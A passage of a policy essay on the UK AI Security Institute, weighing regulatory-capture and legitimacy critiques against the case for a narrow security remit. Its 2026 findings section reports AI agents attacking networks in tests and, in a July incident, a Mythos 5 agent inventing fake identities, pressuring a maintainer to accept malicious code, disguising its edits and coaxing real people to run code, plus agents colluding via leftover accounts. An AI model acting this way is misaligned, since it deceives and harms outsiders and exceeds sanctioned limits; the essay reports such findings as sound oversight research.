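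*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three conditions that make capture more likely: rapid innovation, companies that know much more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in a few hands. All three apply to frontier AI. AISI was supposed to narrow the knowledge gap by giving the government its own experts, and it probably has. But AISI could understand the models much better than other officials do and still hesitate to criticise the companies that supply them.

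The evidence of softening is thin so far. AISI declined to name the models in its first published results, which is consistent with protecting its access, but it may have had other reasons, such as not telling criminals which model was easiest to misuse. It also named GPT-4o in the persuasion study that found the newer version less accurate, though anyone could use that model by then, so AISI did not need OpenAI's permission to test it.

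### Who decides what counts as a danger

At Bletchley, Kak used most of her speech to argue that the summit was neglecting the concentration of power. AI depends on data, computing power, skilled people and capital, and a few companies have most of each. Delegates kept assuming that larger models would be more capable. She argued that if governments accept this, they also accept growing dependence on the few companies that can afford these models, including Nvidia for chips and Amazon, Google and Microsoft for cloud computing. She thought this was bad for innovation, national security and above all democracy.

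If Kak is right, developers could shape the agenda without saying anything false about biological weapons. They would only need officials to spend their time on what the models can do rather than on who owns them. The British government was not wholly neglecting ownership, since its competition authority had already published a report on these models, but the topic was mostly missing from the summit that launched AISI.

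The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee found in *Large language models and generative AI* (February 2024) that the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. It recommended measures against "inadvertent regulatory capture and groupthink", including outside challenge to policy, better technical training for officials, and checks on how new standards would affect competition. More than two years before Clifford resigned, it also wanted the government to say more publicly about how it handled the conflicts of interest of people in senior AI roles.

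The committee's position only partly supports the civil-society critics. It wanted more attention to near-term security and social risks, but it also wanted the government to be more positive about AI so that Britain would not miss the commercial benefits. Most developers would welcome a more positive government. The committee warned of a risk of capture but did not find that capture had happened.

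Wei and colleagues looked at how capture might happen in the United States. In January and February 2024 they interviewed 17 sets of experts from government, universities and civil society, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The channels of influence that most interviewees raised were:

- agenda-setting (15 interviews)
- advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings (13)
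- influence through academics (10)
- control of information (9)
- the status of industry experts and executives (7)
- influence through the media (7)

A British think-tank expert said companies held workshops for policymakers that framed which harms of AI were important. Another interviewee said companies like to argue about technical details, where they know more than anyone else. A debate about test scores can also shut out groups that have a stake in the policy but no machine-learning engineers. Both points apply to AISI, whose work is highly technical.

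Yet most interviewees did not think companies had captured American policy. They mainly feared that regulation would be too weak or absent. Only three discussed companies using rules to hold back competitors, although this is the form of capture that people most often allege when developers warn of catastrophe. The interviews record mostly American opinions from early 2024, so they are more useful for deciding where to look for capture at AISI than for establishing whether it exists.

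Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in a larger study of news coverage, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They identified 27 methods of capture and counted 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, 75 of which were Reuters reports published around the time of the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits. The most common arguments in favour of the industry were that regulation stifles innovation (16% of articles) and that it is red tape (15%), followed by appeals to the national interest.

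Those are arguments against regulating AI at all, and AISI's warnings make them harder to defend. The study has limits, though. Birhane and colleagues chose the other 25 articles from a collection about capture, and they say they did not measure how much capture occurs. The two people who read each article initially identified exactly the same methods in only 21 of the 100, and settled the rest by discussion. The list of methods includes exaggerating what AI can do and playing down its risks, so a company could be counted for saying either that its models are extremely powerful or that they are harmless.

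Companies may have a different reason to like institutes such as AISI. An institute that can test models but not block them might suit a developer very well if ministers treat it as a substitute for law. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American developers offered the government voluntary cooperation while asking for relief from regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic both proposed that federal agencies develop the ability to assess powerful models quickly.

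### The replies

Defenders of AISI reply that a claim can be useful to companies and still be true. A chemical company might profit from public fear of a rival's pesticide, but toxicologists would still need to test the pesticide. This answers critics who dismiss catastrophic risk because developers talk about it, but it doesn't answer Kak, who asked which true claims get the government's attention.

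Another reply is that scientists with no stake in these companies share their worries. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's models, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Yoshua Bengio, an academic of similar standing, chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which covers loss of control and weapons as well as more ordinary harms. Its reviewers included the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

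This is good evidence that companies did not invent the concern. The evidence would be stronger if the report were fully separate from AISI, which provides its secretariat. Reviewers also do not necessarily agree with everything in a report, and many other independent scientists think the danger of losing control of AI is exaggerated.

AI companies have also opposed legislation on catastrophic risk. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against harms such as mass casualties. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, Anthropic asked for changes before giving it cautious support, and the governor vetoed it. If talk of catastrophe were mainly a scheme to get rules that shut out smaller rivals, large developers should have welcomed the bill. But the companies' opposition is consistent with the theory that developers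 prefer a voluntary institute to a binding law.

Finally, AISI has published findings that embarrass developers, including weak safeguards, cheating in tests and unauthorised attacks by AI agents. A fully captured institute would not publish such findings, but a partly captured one might, as long as they did little harm to any company.

### Telling capture from agreement

AISI and the developers agree that some dangers are severe. To find out why they agree, one would have to compare what AISI did in cases where their interests diverge with what an independent body would have done.

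| Evidence | Would suggest capture | Would suggest honest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on models that AISI can and cannot test without permission | It is gentler about models for which it needs permission | It describes similar faults in similar terms |
| Drafts that AISI shows to developers | Criticism disappears without a scientific reason | Changes correct errors or remove dangerous detail |
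| Choice of subjects | AISI drops a subject after developers object | AISI's own assessment of the risk explains the change |
| Advice on laws that developers oppose | AISI repeats their arguments without checking them | Its advice follows its test results, whoever benefits |

Outsiders could start on the first comparison now by checking whether AISI names open-weight models, and describes their faults, more readily than it does with models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it without the developer's consent, so AISI has no access to lose by criticising it. Outsiders would have to allow for politics, because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese and a British institute might be harsher about them for that reason.

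The removal of bias as a subject of AISI's work in February 2025 is an obvious case for the third comparison. There is no public evidence that Anthropic or any other developer asked for the change. The government did announce a new partnership with Anthropic in the same press release, which might raise suspicion, but the partnership was mostly about using AI in public services. The new American administration's hostility to work on AI bias is at least as plausible an explanation as pressure from developers. The government's correspondence with developers from the preceding weeks could help settle this, as could the terms on which developers let AISI test their models, especially any right to see or delay its reports.

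## The objection that the public had no say

Even if no developer had any influence over AISI, ordinary people might have had none either. Critics often put this by saying that AISI lacks legitimacy, a word that covers several complaints. Political scientists distinguish three sources from which a public decision can draw its legitimacy:

- Representation: the people affected, or others who speak for them, helped to shape the decision.
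- Procedure: whoever decided did so openly, under known rules, and has to answer for it afterwards.
- Results: the decision serves the public.

A public body can be weak on representation but strong on openness or results. A central bank represents hardly anybody, but most people accept it if it explains its decisions and keeps prices stable. AISI could likewise be legitimate without much public consultation, provided that it is open about its work and the work benefits people. Critics who show only that ministers consulted few people have found a real fault, but AISI might make up for it through openness and useful work.

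### Who was at Bletchley Park

Complaints about representation began before AISI existed, with the summit at which Britain launched it. In *AI Safety is a Social Problem*, Coldicutt (2023) called the summit a closed-door, invitation-only event and pointed out that the press release announcing it had quoted five companies and nobody from universities or civil society. Her organisation, Promising Trouble, arranged a free 154-ticket forum in London for the day before the summit, aimed at campaigners and people with direct experience of AI's effects.

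The guest list was broader than the press release had suggested. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 46 academic and civil-society bodies, 40 industry bodies, 27 foreign governments and seven multilateral organisations. Half of the industry bodies were headquartered in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

The summit therefore included more than ministers and technology companies. But more than a third of the 46 organisations were universities or parts of universities, and several others, such as the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, are best known for warning about extinction. The list includes no trade union and none of the three organisers of the open letter to Sunak. The AI Now Institute, which had signed that letter, did attend, and Kak addressed government leaders and company executives on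 the second day. Some of the summit's critics therefore took part, but organisations that represent workers or benefit claimants, the people those critics were worried about, were much less well represented.

The minister also hosted a roundtable with civil-society groups before the summit, and bodies such as the Royal Society and the British Academy ran their own sessions. A parliamentarian complained in City AM's *Why the next part of the Government's AI safety plan* that the only parts open to everyone were question-and-answer sessions on X and LinkedIn. After the summit, ministers said in a statement to the UK Parliament that the 28 governments that signed its declaration represented a majority of the world's population. That is true only in the sense that a government represents everyone it rules, including people in signatory countries such as China and Saudi Arabia who cannot vote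 their governments out.

Seven of the organisations at the summit and five individual experts issued a joint statement on the summit's first day, which the Ada Lovelace Institute published as *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023). They asked governments to enforce existing laws, to require independent testing at every stage of an AI system's life, and to give people redress when things go wrong. They also said that any institute that came out of the summit should examine systems where people use them and ask whether AI is the right tool for the task. They wanted its research to be clearly independent of industry, with regulators and researchers setting the terms of access.

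One of the signatories was the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, so wanting broader participation is evidently compatible with worrying about catastrophe. The signatories, who were invited experts and had not been elected, acknowledged that theirs were "the perspectives of a limited few" and could not stand in for the many communities that AI affects.

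Their views did reach the official record. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that participants asked for current harms to be tackled with the same energy and urgency as those at the frontier. The host wrote the summary and did not attribute any views, so it is hard to tell how many of the roughly 150 people present held them. Being heard at the summit also did not guarantee influence over later decisions. Fifteen months later, Kyle told the institute not to focus on bias.

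### The People's Panel on AI

Connected by Data, one of the organisers of the open letter, tried to include people who were not experts. For the week of the summit it convened the People's Panel on AI, 11 people chosen by lot to reflect the variety of the population. They attended talks and debates and questioned speakers at the AI Fringe, a series of events in London, and then wrote recommendations together.

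The panel asked for a global body to govern AI and a British system that gave citizens a central role in decisions. It also wanted training to help people through changes at work, more public awareness of AI, and a continuing national conversation that included panels like this one.

Eleven people are too few to show what share of the country holds a view, and a different eleven might have produced a different list. Such a panel is valuable because its members form their opinions after hearing evidence, which few survey respondents have done. But the panel's recommendations were mostly about who should decide and how to help people adapt, and it did not rank bias relative to bioweapons. The panel is decent evidence that ordinary people can contribute to a technical debate, but not a good guide to what they would want AISI to test. It also had no official standing, so ministers were free to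 ignore it.

### What the public wants, and what the minister said it wanted

The best source of survey figures is the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), produced with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The researchers invited 5,650 members of a randomly recruited standing panel, and 3,513 answered in October and November 2024. The researchers included extra people from groups that surveys often underrepresent: people with low incomes or few digital skills, and Black and Asian people.

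| What people reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Had met online harm that may have been AI-generated, at least a few times | 67% |
| Were somewhat or very concerned about the spread of such harm | 94% |
| Would be more comfortable with AI if laws and regulations governed it | 72% |
| Thought it important that government or regulators could stop the use of a seriously harmful product | 88% |
| Did not feel that decisions about AI represented their views and values | 50% |

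Not all of this supports the critics. The researchers asked about four kinds of online harm: fraud, deepfakes, false information, and content promoting violence or hate. For each, at least a fifth of people were unsure whether what they had encountered was made by AI. None of the four is discrimination, and fraud was on Kyle's list of things the renamed institute should study, so the harms people report encountering are closer to his remit than to the open letter's examples.

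That may be because people seldom know when an algorithm has been used to judge them. Only 18% had heard of AI being used to assess eligibility for welfare benefits, compared with 93% for driverless cars. When the researchers described the welfare systems, 59% were concerned about them, up from 44% two years earlier. An average of the whole population can also hide the worries of the people most likely to be harmed. The researchers found that 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people were concerned about facial recognition in policing, compared with 39% of the public as a whole.

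The figures on regulation are less ambiguous. Support for laws had risen from 62% in the previous survey, and NatCen, the research centre that runs the panel, reported that people across the political spectrum shared it. In later polling for the Ada Lovelace Institute, 89% supported an independent regulator with enforcement powers, according to TechRound. I would expect high support on any such question, though, because people can agree that someone should be able to stop a dangerous product without giving anything up. They might answer differently if the question mentioned delays or higher prices.

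In February 2025, Kyle said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the change matched what "most people would expect" of such an institute, and he wrote in his letter to Onwurah that it "brings us into line with public expectations". He cited no survey in either place. There may not have been one to cite, because published polls cover AI in general or particular uses of it, and hardly anyone has an opinion on the remit of a government laboratory.

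One half of his claim is plausible. People probably do expect the state to deal with catastrophic dangers. In January 2025 YouGov polled British adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, and found that 60% favoured banning the development of AI smarter than humans and 87% wanted a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release. ControlAI chose the subject, and many respondents had perhaps never thought about it before, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, it would be odd to conclude from them that the public wants AISI to stop testing for loss of control.

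I can find no evidence in any of these polls for the other half, that people expected the institute to leave bias alone. When the Ada Lovelace Institute asked about chatbots such as ChatGPT, half of the public chose biased content as a concern, slightly more than chose harmful content. The catastrophic focus also doesn't cover what worries people most. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that seven in ten were worried about AI's economic effects, half thought those effects would be worse than a normal recession, and one in five expected civil unrest. This evidence suggests that the public wants the government to deal with nearly all of these problems, but nobody has asked people what they would give up.

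### What AISI tells the public and Parliament

Opinion polls can show whether an institute's remit is popular, but not whether its procedures are open and properly explained.

AISI publishes a fair amount, including research papers, reports on general trends, and testing software that others can use. It withholds much of what it learns about particular models, because criminals could use some of it and developers shared some of it in confidence. At Bletchley the government promised that it would "seek to make the work of the Safety Institute widely available", but AISI has no act of Parliament of its own, so no law spells out what that means. Anyone can make a freedom of information request, but exemptions for national security and commercial interests could cover much of AISI's work.

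In practice, publication depends on AISI and on ministers. Burnham asked AISI to publish its November letter within days of receiving it. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, he also read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other Commons committees. But if he had kept the letter to himself, the public would probably not have known it existed.

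Earlier that autumn, MPs had relied on a newspaper report to know what to ask. After the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised it at Prime Minister's Questions. In the reply quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and said it could also help keep the country safe, but did not explain what had happened to the model.

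The most direct complaint came from a parliamentary committee that had struggled to arrange a meeting with AISI. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, on 7 September. The committee had asked in July for a meeting, which it needed for an inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce. AISI did not confirm the request for almost two months, then suggested a date in the party-conference recess, when MPs would be away. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament," Byrne wrote. He asked AISI to reply by 15 September with a date in a week when Parliament was sitting.

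This is one side of a scheduling dispute, and AISI had a busy summer. A slow reply is not a refusal, and de Zoete gave evidence to a parliamentary committee that same month. Even so, the delay is a bad sign for a body whose accountability depends so heavily on questions from ministers and MPs. The inquiry was also about work, the subject the unions say AISI neglects. Any bad feeling had passed by November, when the committee described AISI as an internationally recognised centre of expertise, according to the Society for Computers & Law.

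### Who decides what "safety" means

Some critics think the public lost its say earlier, when specialists settled what the word "safety" covers. Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who had led the White House science office, made this argument in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in July 2023, soon after the British government had put £100 million into the taskforce that became AISI. (Nelson later signed the communique from Bletchley.) They argued that engineering alone cannot make AI safe, since the dangers also depend on who controls a system and whom it affects. In their view, no group of experts, and certainly not technologists alone, should decide which risks count, which harms matter and whose values a safe system should follow.

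The invented hiring tool that rejected applicants with long career breaks, for example, did what its seller intended. Somebody has to judge whether rejecting those applicants counts as a failure, because a test cannot determine this.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) make a related, more detailed argument in *What Is AI Safety?*, which compares several definitions of the field. On the Safety Conception, research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. On the Catastrophic Conception, the field is wholly or mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many researchers would give the broad definition if asked, but work according to the narrow one.

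They then imagine a research community built on each definition. Under the broad one, funders choose projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent, and politicians consult anyone who knows how to prevent harm. Under the narrow one, projects on present or smaller harms automatically get lower priority. Politicians who want advice on AI safety don't consult the people who know about those harms, because those people no longer count as safety experts.

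Harding and Kirk-Giannini believe that this would make catastrophes harder to prevent as well. A language model produces hate speech for much the same reason it produces bomb instructions, since both were in the text it learned from, so researchers who study one may have something to teach those who study the other. Some worry that a broad definition would leave too few resources for work on catastrophe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that this work would keep its priority if it prevented the most harm. They suspect that it would not, but offer no estimate.

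I find the point about experts more convincing than the comparison of communities. A community that chooses projects by how much harm they prevent will, almost by definition, prevent more harm than one that chooses any other way. Estimating the harm is difficult because someone has to decide how a one-in-a-thousand chance of an engineered epidemic compares with ten thousand unfair rejections, and people who agree on every fact may still disagree about that. This is Lazar and Nelson's question again, and a wider definition of safety doesn't answer it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves put most questions about power and legitimacy outside the field, since these are not naturally questions about reducing harm.

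It's also doubtful that the exclusion has gone far in Britain. The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, was at Bletchley. The equality regulator and the Ada Lovelace Institute have both given evidence to Parliament. AISI no longer has "safety" in its name, and a government can consult one body about security and others about discrimination. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's warning applies if AISI becomes the body that ministers turn to about AI in general, and there are signs of this. Burnham has set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs, and according to the Prime Minister's Office he prepared for his November warning by talking to AISI and to the heads of AI companies. If the committee hears mainly from them, people who know about benefits or hiring will struggle to be heard, without anyone having decided to exclude them.

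### Ministers, secrecy and technical work

The usual defence of AISI is that elected ministers set its remit. Kyle said in Munich that its staff "are not politicians – nor should they be". The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants much the same division of labour, in which ministers who answer to Parliament would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply the evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules. I think this is right but incomplete. If AISI's scientists chose for themselves how much danger the country should tolerate, critics would have a much stronger complaint than they do now.

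Ministers also have some mandate for the focus on advanced models. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. But it did not tell voters that the institute would drop bias from its remit, and the promised law had not arrived when the committee reported in November 2026. Voters choose a government for many reasons, and the institute's remit is unlikely to be one of them. The election therefore gives Kyle the authority to change the remit but doesn't support his claim that people agreed with the change.

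Security work needs secrecy. AISI should not publish the prompts that got a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax, and the same reasoning might justify withholding details of a dangerous weakness until the developer has fixed it. But it does not justify withholding the reasons for dropping a subject, the terms on which developers grant access, or the date of a meeting with MPs. Information kept from the public can also still be shared with Parliament, which already has a committee that examines the intelligence agencies in private.

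A further reply is that a technical body need not be representative. We don't elect the people who test drinking water, and a randomly chosen panel would be no better at working out whether a model can hack into a bank. This rebuts any suggestion that AISI's staff should mirror the population, but few critics suggest it. They mostly want a say in which dangers the staff look for, and that choice is only partly technical. Kyle overlooked this in his speech when he described the scientists as working on "the most serious emerging risks", as if seriousness were a purely technical matter.

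AISI's best claim to legitimacy may be its results. In November 2026 a cyberattack hit the Department for Work and Pensions, and Burnham told MPs that its speed and nature pointed to the use of AI tools. The department pays benefits to many of the people on whose behalf critics object to AISI's priorities. Payments continued and there was no sign that anyone had taken personal data, but a worse attack could have left claimants without money for food or rent, so they too have a stake in research on cyberattacks. Whether AISI's research helped on this occasion is not public. That weakens the defence, because results can make up for a lack of consultation only when people can see them.

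## The case for a specialised institute

Someone can accept most of the critics' complaints and still think that AISI should keep a narrow remit. Defenders of that remit argue that some dangers need work before they harm anyone, and that a small technical body inside government is better suited to that work than to most other work on AI. They give several separate reasons for this, not all of which justify the same remit, and they rarely argue that discrimination is unimportant.

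### Harms that nobody can put right afterwards

In her foreword to AISI's founding document from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, Donelan wrote that the government was "not waiting to react" to AI's impacts. For some harms, waiting is a reasonable policy. If a tax office wrongly stops a family's child benefit, it can restore the payments and correct its data. The remedy may come late, but officials can learn from the mistake and avoid repeating it. Officials would get no such second chance with an engineered epidemic. A government that set its priorities by past cases would start work on an unprecedented danger only after the first disaster.

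A simple calculation of expected loss shows how far this reasoning goes. All the figures in it are invented. Suppose that a faulty benefits system is certain to cost families £50 million every year. An engineered epidemic would cost £500 billion, and the chance of one is 1 in 1,000 each year. The expected loss from the epidemic is:

£500 billion × 1/1,000 = £500 million a year

That is ten times the loss from the benefits system, even though 99 decades out of 100 would pass without an epidemic. But nobody knows the probability of such an event with any precision. Suppose estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Suppose also that spending £10 million on testing models would reduce the probability by a hundredth of its value, while spending the same amount on checking benefits data would halve the harm from the faulty system.

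| Danger (invented figures) | Expected loss per year | Loss that £10m would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty benefits system, certain | £50m | £25m |
| Epidemic, 1 in 10,000 | £50m | £0.5m |
| Epidemic, 1 in 1,000 | £500m | £5m |
| Epidemic, 1 in 100 | £5bn | £50m |

Testing is the better use of the money only if the probability is above 1 in 200. At 1 in 1,000, the epidemic is still a much larger danger, but the benefits work prevents five times as much loss because testing removes so little of the risk. Averaging the three estimates doesn't help much either, because the highest would account for 90% of an equally weighted average. The decision would still depend almost entirely on whether that estimate is credible.

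Critics can fairly point out that some of the highest estimates come from people who work for developers. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to LBC. That is one person's judgement, and a finance ministry would want better grounds for a budget. Defenders can answer that a sum in pounds understates their case, because a government can repay families but can't bring back the dead. This is true, although documented harms can be permanent too, as when someone loses a home over a wrong benefits decision and never gets it back.

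The argument from irreversibility can also support stronger measures than AISI's defenders want. In July 2026 a parliamentarian argued in PoliticsHome that if anyone builds a superintelligent AI with today's methods, nobody will be able to control it. If so, testing the finished system would be too late, and the parliamentarian therefore proposed a ban. The argument best supports a testing institute where a danger grows in stages that tests can detect, with enough time between stages to act.

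### What AISI found in 2026

AISI's tests can't supply the missing probability, but in 2026 they gave much better grounds for thinking that some of these dangers are real.

In April AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too powerful for general release. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the main test, a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and did so in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

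Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts that May. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could easily be chance. The report's more telling result is that the newer version also solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. No model had solved it before. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes Cooling Tower as a simulation of an industrial control system.

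Both networks were easier targets than a well-run company's because they had no active defenders and the model wasn't penalised for setting off alarms. In April AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended businesses by itself once it had access to their networks, but that the test couldn't show how well it would do against good defences.

AISI had told the model to attack in those tests, but in July agents attacked people AISI had never meant them to target. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff were comparing a new simulated network with an existing one, and ran seven models on them 122 times in total. They gave the agents open internet access to download tools, and switched off the filters developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

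| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

The 19 actions were not 19 separate incidents, because most belonged to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. It tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project, in roughly these steps:

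1. It researched the people who maintain the project.
2. It created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code.
3. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless.
4. It sent files and messages to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

An agent also left public notes offering to collaborate with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

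The maintainer refused the code. On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and stopped every run within an hour. They have found no real-world harm. But AISI admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse result, and that a more capable agent might have got past it.

AISI's own mistakes contributed to the incident. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and AISI's monitoring was not designed to watch a test as it ran. But some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI also can't yet say when the agents understood that the people they were deceiving were real. The incident therefore shows what such agents can do with a hard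 task and few restraints, but not how often they would do it in ordinary use.

Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the developers' products. That seems unlikely, because GitHub, which hosts the project, confirmed that some of the actions broke its terms of service, and AISI published embarrassing errors of its own. The behaviour also appeared outside this one badly prepared test. In September AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this type in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

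AISI's evidence about people losing control of AI altogether is weaker. Its directors wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, though they remained "highly uncertain", as The Straits Times reported. According to Inc. Russia's summary of their reasoning (2026), if models write more code and run more experiments than people can check, developers will have to use other AI systems to check the work, and any errors these miss may affect the next generation of models. The directors acknowledged that shortages of computing power and training data could slow this, and that many of their figures came from the developers. None of these findings shows whether AI has made an engineered epidemic more likely.

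### What remains of the charge that the risks are remote

Some critics in 2023 suggested that the subjects AISI studied were science fiction. The findings of 2026 have made that claim out of date for cyberattacks and for agents that deceive people without being told to. Since the July incident, there is a documented case of an AI agent trying to deceive a programmer. Critics who want the government to work from documented cases now have a reason to support some of AISI's work.

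Doubts about extinction have held up much better. An agent that failed to fool a software project's maintainer is very far from being able to cause human extinction, and AISI's directors were careful not to claim they could predict where the trend leads.

The signatories of the open letter to Sunak mostly objected to the summit's priorities, saying that it focused on future dangers and passed over people whom AI was already harming. A successful attack on a simulated network doesn't refute that, or show that anyone supervises the software in benefits offices or that laboratory tests can predict discrimination. AISI could run the July tests only because Anthropic and OpenAI let it use their models with the filters off, so it depends on developers as much as before. Critics who object that the public had no say have gained an example, because the people whom the agents tried to deceive had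 never agreed to take part in a government experiment.

### Scarce skill

Even if the dangers are real, that alone doesn't justify an institute that studies little else. The usual reason for specialising is that few people can do this testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI's technical staff "its most critical asset" and warn against overstretching them. Araujo and colleagues argue that the first institutes benefited from being small, full of experts and free of complicated procedures. They add that an agency needs more procedure as it gets closer to decisions such as who receives welfare, because it then has to show that it is fair and open.

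The July incident gives this argument some support. AISI accepted that it had been too slow to reconsider giving agents internet access as models improved, and an institute that struggles to keep up with its main subject has good reason to be wary of taking on more.

But the people who attack simulated networks are rarely the people who would measure discrimination, so with enough money AISI could hire the second group without losing the first. Its programme is also more varied than the argument implies. AISI has recently published work on chatbots that flatter their users and on whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. If it can spare staff for these, it could probably spare a few to check how a model ranks CVs. Cavanaugh and Camilleri themselves want AISI to take on new work, helping British firms that check AI systems to become trusted suppliers, and they accept that this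 would need a wider mandate.

A shortage of specialists' time would justify running bias tests later, but not dropping them. AISI may have a model for only a few weeks before release, and a serious cyber capability could do damage within days of reaching the public. Discrimination in hiring builds up over months, so AISI could test for it after release, when its specialists are less busy.

### What only a state body can combine

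To judge whether a chatbot's advice would help someone make a biological weapon, testers need to know which steps are hardest and how much of the answer is already public. Governments keep some of that knowledge secret from universities and AI developers. A government institute can have both the secret knowledge and access to a developer's model. Araujo and colleagues suggest that the institutes may have benefited from sensitive information that other agencies would not share outside government. They also think that being part of the state helped the institutes negotiate access, because companies that refused might later be compelled to grant it.

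Kyle (2025) drew on AISI's position inside government when he told Parliament that it would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre. This position also helps warnings travel quickly. The government cited AISI's work on Mythos when it warned company leaders about AI-assisted attacks, according to WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*. A university group with the same findings would have had to persuade officials first.

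Bias research seldom needs secret information. Anyone with an account can test a public chatbot for bias by sending it thousands of CVs, so a government can pay a university to do this research. That is a strong reason for AISI to put weapons and cyberattacks first.

This argument is less convincing as a reason to leave bias out, because AISI also has rare early access to models, which would be just as useful for bias tests. It also doesn't explain all of AISI's present work, since the institute's persuasion experiments needed volunteers and computing power but no classified information.

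The AI Now Institute (2025) objected to the defence connection itself. It interpreted the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence, and warned that these models have security weaknesses of their own. Kyle had presented the partnership as a way to assess risk, and there is little public evidence that AISI helps the armed forces to adopt AI. But an institute that relies on defence scientists for secret information might find it awkward to tell them that a model they want is unsafe. Outsiders also can't check conclusions that rest on classified evidence.

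### Surviving a change of government

People disagree about what counts as bias or acceptable speech, often along party lines. An institute that ruled on such questions might make enemies who would close it when they took office, which would also end its work on weapons. Kyle hinted at this when he said in Munich that AISI's scientists were not politicians. Araujo and colleagues make a related point, that the first institutes avoided political complications by staying out of regulation.

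The best evidence for this worry comes from the United States, where the Trump administration dropped the language of safety and fairness but kept its institute to work on security. An institute known mainly for fairness research might not have survived.

British experience fits the argument less well. The Conservatives founded AISI with bias on its list of subjects, and Labour kept the institute after winning the 2024 election. When Labour dropped bias seven months later, no incoming government was threatening to close the institute. Work on catastrophic risk is not politically safe either. According to the Associated Press, Trump has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Nineteen months after AISI became a security institute, the White House asked developers to keep new models from it.

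AISI could also measure bias without ruling on it, which would be less provocative. If ministers want the institute to last, an act of Parliament would protect it more directly than avoiding awkward subjects. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) recommends making AISI an independent body in law, with limited political control. It cites the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an earlier government body that was less effective because it never got the independence it was promised. A later Parliament could repeal such an act but would have to do so openly.

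### Discrimination law and testing laboratories

Discrimination cases need someone who can demand an employer's records, hear its reasons and order it to stop. AISI has no such powers, and the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, argues that it should not acquire them. The think tank consulted people from industry, universities and civil society for its paper, and concludes that regulators who know a sector are best placed to deal with AI's effects there. It also warns that AISI would lose its standing as a trusted technical adviser if it became a regulator.

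This is a good reason for AISI not to take up individual complaints. It doesn't show that AISI should avoid studying discrimination, because the same reasoning would exclude much of its current work. AISI can't arrest fraudsters, yet Kyle gave it a team to study criminal misuse and left enforcement to the police. AISI could likewise study discrimination by frontier models and leave enforcement to the EHRC.

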